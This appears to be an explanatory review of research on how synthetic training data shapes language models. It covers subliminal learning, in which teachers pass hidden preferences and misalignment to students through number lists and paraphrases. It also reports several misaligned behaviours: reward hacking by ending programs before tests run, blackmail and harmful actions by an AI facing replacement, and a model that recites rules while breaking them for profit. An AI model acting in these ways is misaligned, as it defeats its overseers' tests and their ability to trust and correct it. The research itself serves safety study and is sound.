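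More replies per round give each learner better evidence about its teacher, which slows the drift. Consistent with this, Roe and colleagues found that larger datasets preserved traits, while traits often faded with smaller ones. Restarting from the initial model gives every student the same starting tendencies, which act as the prior. The comparison is loose because training a neural network isn't exact Bayesian inference, but Guo and colleagues cite evidence of similar drift in learners that don't follow Bayes' rule.

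Whether settling helps depends on where the fault came from. If one round accidentally makes an honest model slightly evasive, later rounds will tend to remove the evasiveness. But later rounds can also remove an improvement. Suppose a developer revises one dataset to make a flattering model frank, then restarts from the initial model in every later round and leaves the later data unrevised. The frankness will tend to fade, and the initial model's flattery will return. To keep the improvement, the developer has to revise the data again in each round or keep the revised examples in the dataset.

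Restarting also doesn't protect against faults that pass through the data. Guo and colleagues trained two models with seven billion parameters for ten rounds, restarting each round from the original weights and finetuning on 50,000 passages from the previous round's model. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, as in "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student". Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

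The score held up when a separate model selected the best 70% of the passages, based on whether a reader could recover and summarise their content. Keeping a random 70% didn't prevent the eventual decline. Without the model's filter, a developer who stopped measuring after three rounds would have seen the score improve and missed the later decline.

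## Does reading the dataset show what the student will learn?

Much of the method's appeal is that developers can read a dataset before any student trains on it, but accurate and polite replies don't guarantee an accurate and polite student. A student can acquire a teacher's preferences from text that has nothing to do with those preferences. It can also draw lessons that a reader would be unlikely to predict, even from text that is easy to read.

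### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can develop a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a system prompt telling it that it loved owls, then had it continue short sequences of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a repeat of the experiment, in which the prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A program discards any reply containing anything except numbers in the requested format. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the system prompt, and trains on the remaining replies.

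Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, report that Cloud and colleagues' students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Students of a teacher finetuned to behave badly also became misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the data. Skills can pass between models in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

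A filter that looks for owls has nothing to remove from these lists, but they differ from an ordinary model's lists. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An inspector who had an unbiased model's lists for comparison could therefore notice the unusual frequencies, but nothing about a number like 654 would suggest owls.

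### Why the student moves towards its teacher

A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to a number question is u + v and its liking for owls is u. The teacher and student both start with u and v at zero. Someone makes the teacher like owls by raising its u to 1, which also changes its answer to 1. The student is then trained to match that answer. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, so it raises the student's u and v equally until both are 0.5. The student now gives the same answer as the teacher and has half the teacher's liking for owls.

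If we add another number question, whose answer is u − v, the teacher again answers 1. Only u = 1 and v = 0 fits both answers, so a student trained on both learns the whole preference. But in a model with different wiring, the liking for owls might be −v. Training that model on the first question alone would make it dislike owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result for a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. A simple version uses squared error. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let J_x record how strongly each weight affects each output on prompt x. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J_x Δ_T. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

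Δ_S = η × average over x of J_xᵀ J_x Δ_T

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η × average over x of |J_x Δ_T|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. It points at least partly towards the teacher whenever the student's and teacher's outputs differ on the prompts, whatever the prompts are about.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers the first step near the shared starting point and may not hold for all of training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the later steps on a small image model with 13 outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten of these outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three unused outputs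 on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Kitkana and Arora trained a student on a dataset in which no one could have found a digit by looking. Most training steps still had a very small component in the direction that improves digit recognition. When they removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three unused outputs as well as before. This component was therefore responsible for the student learning to recognize digits.

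### Students that start from different weights

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started pretraining from different random weights. Tang and colleagues looked harder, training thousands of students under many settings. They compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal with that of control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. These are the results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters:

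| Pretraining of teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The student and teacher therefore don't need to share a starting point, but the effect is usually much weaker when they don't. There were exceptions, including a 61-point increase in a student that shared neither initial weights nor data order with its teacher. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in ordinary use.

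*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the model matters. The researchers found that the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns to shift its own in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, so numbers that push one model towards owls may have no effect on another.

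The teacher's direction also gives a way to predict which preferences will transfer. Blank and colleagues added it to an untrained model's activations and checked whether the model began to favour the teacher's favourite animal. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs it never did, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either. But this test requires access to the teacher and can't be done by reading the dataset.

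If a developer wants to pass on the hasty model's corrected arithmetic but not its flattery, these results suggest using the timetable answers to train a student built on a different base model. But Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, so flattery might transfer differently.

### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can carry a preference when their meaning is fixed in advance. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved dolphins, and had it write many paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness to the original. The researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words related to dolphins. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these.

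This student named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no stated preference. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles but only two to four points for elephants, wolves and owls, and the result for owls could have been due to chance.

The researchers next had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." The student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often, and the same experiment with eagles produced a 12.8-point increase. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant change, so reading about the animals doesn't alone explain the increases.

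Subtle hints in the wording are hard to rule out. A second judge model rejected at most about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and the researchers found nine insults that the teacher had softened or reversed, well under half a percent. The word "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin lover's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's. These differences look too small to matter, but no human checked a general sample of the paraphrases for faithfulness.

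In experiments on a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions. A judge given the preference removes any answer that seems to reveal it, yet students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, even when they belong to a different model family from the teacher. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces in those answers that people and language models could often identify. These traces probably explain why the preference could transfer between models. The signals that transfer across the widest range of models may therefore be among the easier ones to detect by reading the dataset.

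The experiment with insults is also weaker evidence than it seems about whether opposing content can cancel a preference. The neutral teacher's paraphrases didn't make students like dolphins any less, so the insults themselves had little effect on students' preferences. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that training a model to express opinions might have a stronger effect.

The teacher doesn't even have to write the data. In a method called logit-linear selection, it only chooses from an existing set of preference pairs, each with a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻ to a prompt p. If s is an instruction to love owls, each pair gets the score

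w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π gives the teacher's probabilities. The score is high if the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred reply more than it otherwise would. Feng and colleagues trained students on the highest-scoring pairs from existing collections, including one from the question site Stack Exchange, and found that the love of owls could transfer. A checker with a preference might accidentally pass it on in a similar way when choosing among acceptable replies, even if the developer trusts whoever wrote them.

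### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, finetunes a model cheaply by leaving its weights alone and training a small addition to them. For each table of weights W₀, it learns two much thinner tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the addition. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full finetuning can change all 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains only 64,000.

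In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B with 10,000 examples per dataset. They also tried Llama 3.1 8B, which showed almost no effect. They varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and tried full finetuning. The paper lists one learning rate for all of this training. The effect was usually strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full finetuning. In one set of runs, Qwen students of a cat-loving teacher named cats 11% of the time at rank 2, 39% at rank 8 and 1% at rank 256.

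The effect also depended on the system prompt used during testing. The rank-8 students had trained with a standard prompt that introduced the model as Qwen. When the researchers tested them with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the students named cats only 1% of the time. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to reliably pass traits between models.

This conflicts less with the paraphrase study than the titles suggest. Gisler and colleagues trained their students through OpenAI's finetuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses. If the service uses LoRA, both sets of results could be right. Nief and colleagues couldn't test those models because the method is undisclosed, and they didn't test paraphrases. The remaining disagreement is about whether the effect would still occur in the kind of training large developers do.

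Feng and colleagues' results count against the claim in the title. Low ranks need a higher learning rate, and when Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect no longer peaked at middle ranks. It was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 examples, students of a cat-loving teacher named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% after full finetuning. But with 500,000 examples, the preference transferred strongly under full finetuning. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full finetuning in a small Pythia model.

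Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints on training favour simple changes to the model. A student with few examples and a lot of freedom to change can memorise each sequence separately. A general preference for cats is a simpler change that makes all the sequences slightly more likely, so a student tends to learn that instead when it has less freedom or too many sequences to memorise. Consistent with this, penalising large weights in a rank-256 student raised its preference for cats to about the level of an ordinary rank-8 student or higher. Training on the same 10,000 examples 40 times didn't work as well as adding new ones.

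So LoRA isn't necessary for the effect, but the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same system prompt they had trained with, so their results don't overturn the finding that a different prompt can hide the preference. The same dataset can have almost no effect in one training run and a strong effect in another, so an inspector can't tell from the dataset alone which will happen.

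### What a fresh student leaves behind

Some of a model's abilities can also be lost when it is turned into data, which is useful if a developer wants to remove a dangerous one. The earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which Korean stayed hidden in a bilingual model's weights, used an English-only model as the teacher. In practice, a developer doesn't have a teacher that never learned the dangerous subject, so Lee and colleagues first used existing methods to suppress the ability. One of these methods trains the model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when given Korean text.

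The suppressed model seemed to know no Korean, but it relearned the language quickly when the researchers finetuned it on Korean text. They then trained a randomly initialized student to match the suppressed model's outputs. This student learned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They found the same pattern when they suppressed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

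Suppressing an ability can block its effect on a model's output while leaving the parts of the network behind it largely intact. A student that starts with random weights has no such parts and must develop whatever it needs to reproduce its teacher's outputs. If the teacher's Korean has been suppressed, the student can match its predictions, even on Korean text, without learning to understand Korean.

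The student can avoid learning a capability only if the teacher's outputs don't reveal it, so it matters how well that capability was suppressed. In the arithmetic experiment, the most successful suppression method left 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. Another method left 6.8% and 62%, and distillation then gave less protection against relearning.

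Starting from partly damaged weights reduces the computation needed. On the language and arithmetic tasks, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, but used 60% to 80% of the computation and required labeling only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Its results were weaker in a more realistic test, which tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma 2 2B. The method made relearning harder, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods did about as well overall. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little data to repair the damaged model.

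Students can acquire a love of owls from numbers but fail to acquire Korean from a model that still has it in its weights. The difference probably comes from the students' initial weights. The digit-reading student shared its teacher's initial weights, so matching unrelated outputs pulled it towards the teacher's abilities. Lee and colleagues' student started from unrelated random weights, so matching its teacher's outputs gave it little besides the behaviour they showed. Starting from new random weights therefore offers some protection against hidden preferences as well as hidden abilities, though the rare large transfers between different Pythia models suggest that the protection is incomplete.

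### Predicting and tracing the effects of readable data

A dataset with nothing hidden in it can still have effects that surprise the people who made it. The interpretability company Goodfire found a case in OLMo 2 7B, whose preference training used 378,000 pairs of replies. Before this training, the model refused harmful requests, such as to write false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

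Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces this behaviour back to the data. Let h(y) be the model's average activations on reply y, measured before preference training. The researchers computed two differences:

b = average of [h(reply after training) − h(reply before training)], over harmful requests

d = h(preferred reply) − h(rejected reply), for one training pair

They ranked every training pair by the cosine similarity of b and d, which is highest when the two point in the same direction. In most of the top pairs, the prompt asked for crude or explicit writing, and the preferred reply complied while the rejected one refused. A reader might object to a lewd story about a cartoon character, but probably wouldn't guess that training on it could help make a model write disinformation within a word limit.

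Goodfire then changed the data and retrained the model. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs reduced them by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty models had written the replies in the dataset, and removing all the data from the worst four reduced harmful replies by 84%. Once the researchers had computed b, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 for a language model acting as judge. The judge did better, though, when they removed only a few pairs.

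This method needs a trained model and a known fault. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) tries to find faults before training. It runs each pair through a model whose internal concepts researchers have already identified, and measures which concepts the preferred replies activate more than the rejected ones. Goodfire reports that, on about 260,000 pairs used for later OLMo models, its predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models learned (R² of 0.9).

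The predictions also revealed faults that ordinary tests would probably miss. Flattery seemed roughly unchanged overall after training, but the model had begun to praise users who asked profound-sounding but nonsensical questions about physics. It also gave more links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. As a check, the researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the training replies, which made the model mention goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated prompts. Using the method, they found the cause and removed the effect, but they only partly fixed the invented links and the flattery about physics.

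Goodfire developed both methods and is building the predictive one into a product it sells, so independent tests would be valuable. The evidence also covers only preference training, and anyone reading the data could have seen the planted goblins. A method that reads activations might detect a signal that people can't see, but Goodfire doesn't report trying it on number sequences or faithful paraphrases.

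### What an inspector can establish from the data

A careful inspector can show that a dataset is faulty by finding one false statement or swapped label, and can then search for others like it. The inspector can also check which subjects the data cover and, where there is a known standard, whether the answers are correct. Showing that a dataset will have no unwanted effect is much harder, because the effect depends on the student's starting weights and the training settings as well as the text.

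An inspector who has the teacher's base model and suspects a particular trait could do more. Let s be an instruction to have that trait, and compute the average over the dataset of

log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x)

Here p gives the base model's probability of reply y to prompt x. The average is positive if the replies came from the model with that instruction and negative if they came from the model without it, though filtering can shift these values a little. Suppose the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation across replies is 1. No single reply would look suspicious, but with 10,000 replies the standard error is only 0.01, so the pattern would be clear.

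Blank and colleagues' measurements suggest that such a test could work. Steering a model towards a trait generally made it better at predicting numbers from a copy of itself with that trait. Steering OLMo didn't help it predict Qwen's numbers, so the inspector would need the right base model. The inspector would also have to guess the trait.

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly. This is sensible, but the preference a teacher shows when tested doesn't fully determine what it passes on. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers to prefer bears using synthetic documents. Teachers whose documents stated the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it than teachers whose documents stated it at the end, although both groups had about equally strong preferences for bears.

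The most direct check is to train a trial student with the intended starting weights and settings, and compare it with a control student trained on data from a different teacher. One type of question can miss a trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still brought up their teacher's animal in everyday answers. A trait may also appear under only some system prompts, so it is important to test several.

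## Do values taught by data survive later training and new situations?

A trial student shows what a dataset has taught by the time training on it ends. Developers usually then train the model on other things and release it into situations that no example covered. Suppose a developer uses articles and sample chats to teach a model to be honest about its mistakes. For the lesson to last, the model has to admit errors during real tasks, not just agree that admitting them is good. It has to keep doing so after further training that rewards finished work, and in cases the data never described, such as discovering that another AI has built on its error.

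### When later training favours the same values

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of constitution documents last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- One trained only on ordinary chats and agent tasks, mostly mathematics and coding.
- One read documents about Claude's constitution before the same ordinary training.
- One read the documents and then trained on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour.
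- One read the documents and then trained on high-quality answers to questions about its values.

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness. The team tracked them on the honeypot tests, on questions about the constitution and on a light version of Anthropic's automated audit. The versions trained on the documents kept their lead throughout, and their behaviour continued to improve. If the documents had only taught the model earlier what reinforcement learning teaches anyway, the first version, which was not trained on them, should have caught up.

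This is good evidence that the values can last, but the later training rewarded mostly the same values that the documents taught. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training data, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model that Anthropic trained with the broader methods. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison only suggests that the broader methods carry over better to new situations.

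In a smaller experiment, the team kept the user requests in its harmlessness tasks the same but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Scores on the honeypot tests then improved faster, which fits the team's view that safety training made up of plain chats had left a gap.

### A task in which two motives agree

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined less favourable conditions. They invented a world of sea trade in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. The clerk could either seek profit, by choosing the crew with the lowest total quote, or follow a charter that shares out the work and never mentions price. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has any specialty the voyage needs and has made fewer than three runs that week. The job goes to the qualified crew with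 the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest registry number.

In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has a skill rating of 5. It charges 40 coins up front, 20 per sailor per day, and 65 for its specialty:

40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65 = 405 coins

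The next cheapest crew costs 510 coins, and no other crew has a skill rating above 3, so Kest is the best choice for both profit and the charter. If Kest charged 200 coins more, the crew at 510 would be the best choice for profit, but Kest would still be the best choice under the charter. The researchers could make the two motives agree or conflict by changing only the prices.

Their main model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. One copy read 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, another read about clerks who maximise profit, and a third read unrelated text. After some general chat training, each copy learned to imitate 8,192 sample assignments. In one version of these samples, the two motives always agreed. In two others, the researchers replaced 164 samples, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflicted and the clerk acted on one of them. They then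 tested every model on new cases of conflict. These are the shares of decisions that followed the charter:

| What the model had read | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit documents | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples left the motive open, the documents largely determined it, much as Li and colleagues found with their cheese chats. But 164 contrary examples undid most of this effect. Reading a billion tokens about the charter instead of 190 million raised the figure only from 13% to 17%. A model that had read nothing about the charter followed it 77% of the time after seeing 164 examples that favoured it. Contrary examples weakened the effect of the profit documents less. The model that had read them still chose the cheapest crew in 46%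 of cases, compared with 9% for the model that had read unrelated text.

Only the contrary 2% of examples help distinguish the two motives, because the other 8,028 fit both. A clerk who cared about profit would have made all 8,192 choices, but one who followed the charter would have had to break it 164 times, always in favour of the cheapest crew. If a clerk who follows the charter slips in this way in 1% of conflicts, each contrary example favours profit by 100 to 1, and three are enough to cancel prior odds of a million to one in favour of the charter. A good learner should therefore infer that profit is the motive, and the result may show competent learning as much as fragile values.

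This is still bad news for developers, who hope that documents will lead a model to treat the occasional bad example as an exception. Real training data may well include tasks where cutting a corner earns the reward. Baines and colleagues also tried a balanced mixture, in which 10% of the examples favoured profit and 10% favoured the charter. The documents again lost most of their effect, but a model that copied the proportions in its examples would behave this way whatever documents it had read.

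### Endorsing a value without acting on it

In conversation, the charter model trained on 164 contrary examples was almost indistinguishable from the one trained on none. The two did about equally well on a quiz about the rules, recited the rules about equally often, and gave similar answers when a rule conflicted with profit in ordinary life, such as when a fairness policy requires giving the next order to one supplier but another is cheaper. A developer who tested these models only by talking to them would have missed the change.

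As the charter's choice became more expensive, the model trained only on ambiguous examples kept following the charter at about the same rate, while the model that had seen contrary examples followed it less and less. In a separate test on the smaller Gemma 3 27B, listing the charter's rules in the prompt made a significant difference, but telling the model to follow the charter by name did not.

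*Shallow Beliefs* describes a similar gap between what a model says and what it does. After training on documents that favoured reward hacking, Llama 3.3 70B defended the practice even in debates and under hostile system prompts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass these tests by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran.

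Learning to cheat made the model misbehave more widely, and the documents seemed to make this worse. Averaged over ten measures of misalignment, runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, while runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had already raised misalignment somewhat before the reinforcement learning began. Training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable kept the model's scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

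*Shallow Beliefs* offers the explanation that pretraining probably links cheating to bad character, and a few hundred million tokens may be too few to break the link. To test this, the researchers wrote other documents linking reward hacking to a new trait, judging actions by their consequences. When a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it justified its moral choices by consequences more often. Training on documents could therefore create a new association that shaped later learning, even though it couldn't remove an old one.

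That distinction doesn't explain the result with the ship clerks, because the charter was new to the model and had no old association to overcome. In both failures, something else had already determined the model's behavior, pretraining in one case and the contrary examples in the other.

### Rules that no example showed

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the later examples never demonstrate. Every example followed the charter, but only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew ever decided the outcome. The other two, a limit of three runs a week and a rule about deferrals, appeared only in the documents.

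The models almost always followed the five demonstrated rules, with or without the documents. On the other two rules, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. GLM-4.5-Air's gain is substantial for rules it had only read about, but following a rule about half the time isn't good enough when breaking it would be dangerous.

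About half of the charter documents contained worked cases, in which a clerk applies a rule to particular crews. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions, the gains shrank in both models. In another test, they removed the worked cases for the whole charter and trained Gemma 3 12B on ambiguous examples. The model followed the charter 65% of the time with the usual documents, 37% with descriptions alone, and 22% without any charter documents.

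Much of the documents' effect therefore seems to come from demonstrations inside them. A developer can write a story about a situation too rare or dangerous to stage, so this is less of a problem than it may appear. But nobody can write one about a situation that nobody has thought of, which is where a general value would be most useful.

A second invented world gave a more discouraging result. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The later training examples used four of the rules and never used another four. On problems designed to require the unused rules, GLM-4.5-Air applied them 75% of the time before training on the examples and 50% of the time after 1,024 examples. In the smallest model, the share fell from 48% to 9%. The models may have learned that code in this language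 normally doesn't use these rules, even though no example described them as wrong.

### Reinforcement learning in place of examples

The ship-clerk models had learned the task by imitation. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 26B using reinforcement learning, again on cases where both motives led to the same choice. To get a model that could reason well, they added the weight changes from document training to the finished public version.

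After reinforcement learning, a model that had read about the charter was only about eight percentage points more likely to follow it than a model that hadn't, when answering without written reasoning. Both models chose profit more often than not, although the reward had never favoured profit over the charter. Training by imitation had preserved much more of the documents' effect.

When the model reasoned in writing, the documents gave it a moderate advantage, which reinforcement learning slightly reduced. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases from it, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

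Reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken values. Jagadeesh and colleagues used it to teach beneficial behaviour directly, and report that the improvement held up under adversarial pressure. The results probably differ because their rewards depended on the values, while the clerk's rewards didn't depend on its motive.

### Training on unrelated subjects

Most later training neither supports nor opposes a particular value. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested what such training does to compassion for animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents, such as policy memos and news articles, that linked AI assistants with concern for animal welfare. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then answered 26 new questions, including one from a marine biologist unsure whether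 to remove a newly discovered species from its habitat for study, and another model judged the answers.

The researchers then finetuned both copies on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

| Later unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead fell from 36 points to six and then to half a point, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But the model trained on questions and answers gained 11 points from later training that wasn't about animals. The score probably depends partly on how well a model answers questions in general, so the table doesn't show only a loss of compassion.

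One difference did survive further finetuning. Models trained on the animal documents still showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned compassion for humans. This does not establish that the broader value outlasted the narrower one, because the two results come from different comparisons and the test of compassion for humans had only 15 questions.

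Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used about 5.1 million tokens of documents, compared with 0.2 million tokens of answers. They trained a finished assistant on the documents, whereas Tice and colleagues, whose effects lasted through post-training, included theirs in pretraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that this difference in timing matters. In a separate experiment, they found that ordinary finetuning greatly reduced compassion scores, but reinforcement learning for generally helpful answers did not.

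The effect of the documents also mostly faded in OpenAI's experiment, where the later training covered mathematics, code and reasoning. Scores on nearly all the conversational tests improved during reinforcement learning, whichever documents the model had been trained on. The amount of reinforcement learning affected these scores more than whether the AIs in the documents had behaved well or badly.

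### Why the results differ

How much of the lead survives depends a good deal on whether later training agrees with the documents. The lead persisted when Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded similar values, often faded during unrelated training, and shrank most when examples supported a rival motive. This fits two other 2026 studies that Baines and colleagues summarise. Cho and colleagues found that documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist pressure or when later examples conflicted with the documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that documents can influence which traits spread during later training, depending on the training settings and on cues in the prompt.

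Conflict alone doesn't always remove the lead, however. Baines and colleagues also repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, in which documents about a specification reduced harmful actions by an AI facing replacement. This time they replaced some of the later conversations with ones that opposed the specification. These are the misalignment rates:

| Conversations opposing the specification | With documents | Without documents |
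|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

Opposing conversations made both models worse by similar amounts, so the documents' lead fell only from 38 points to 34. By comparison, the ship clerk's lead over the model that had read unrelated text fell from 53 points to 8. With 20% opposing conversations, the Qwen model that had read the documents returned to the original chat model's rate of 67%.

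The tests may account for some of this difference. The ship clerk's contrary examples showed the same task that the researchers later tested. The Qwen model learned from conversations but was tested on acting on its own inside a company. Examples may override documents in situations like those the examples show, while the documents keep more influence elsewhere. If so, documents will look weak in tests very close to the later examples and strong in tests very close to the documents themselves.

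Scale also matters, and it can help or hurt. The charter documents had no effect on the four-billion-parameter model, the smallest that Baines and colleagues tried, no matter how many were used, but they did affect larger models. Large developers can write far more documents than Baines and colleagues or Brazilek and Tidmarsh used, but they also train their models for far longer afterward.

Data quality could matter just as much. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write documents from the same template, and the students trained on them scored 47%, 38% and 37% on the animal questions. Anthropic repeatedly reviewed and rewrote its documents, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods than theirs. The content may also make a difference. Much human writing already explains why honesty matters, so documents about honesty build on what the model has already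 learned, while a rule that breaks ties by counting deferrals lacks that support.

One large experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train copies of the same model on simple documents, carefully revised documents or unrelated text, in two amounts. They would then give each copy further training that supports the documents' values, ignores them, or opposes them in 2% of examples. Every copy would take three tests: a conversation about the values, the task from its further training, and an unfamiliar task. The main measure would be how much higher each copy scored than one trained on unrelated text and then given the same further training, since further training changes every copy's scores.

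If the lead's survival depends on agreement, the lead should shrink mainly when the later training opposes the values. If it depends on quality, the revised documents should keep more of their lead under all three kinds of later training. If it depends on the amount of text, the lead from larger sets should last longer. A lead that appears in one test but not in another would suggest that the choice of test matters. Each combination would need several training runs, because most of Baines and colleagues' results come from only one.

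The same project could also test whether contrary examples weaken a model's values by teaching it a different goal or simply by breaking the charter. In one version, the choice in each of the 164 examples would be the cheapest crew, as before. In another, it would be a crew picked at random, in violation of the charter. If the model still followed the charter about 90% of the time after training on the random violations, its values could withstand ordinary mistakes in later data, and developers could concentrate on finding examples that consistently reward a different goal. If the random violations did as much harm as the cheapest-crew ones, even scattered errors in later data would threaten the model's values.
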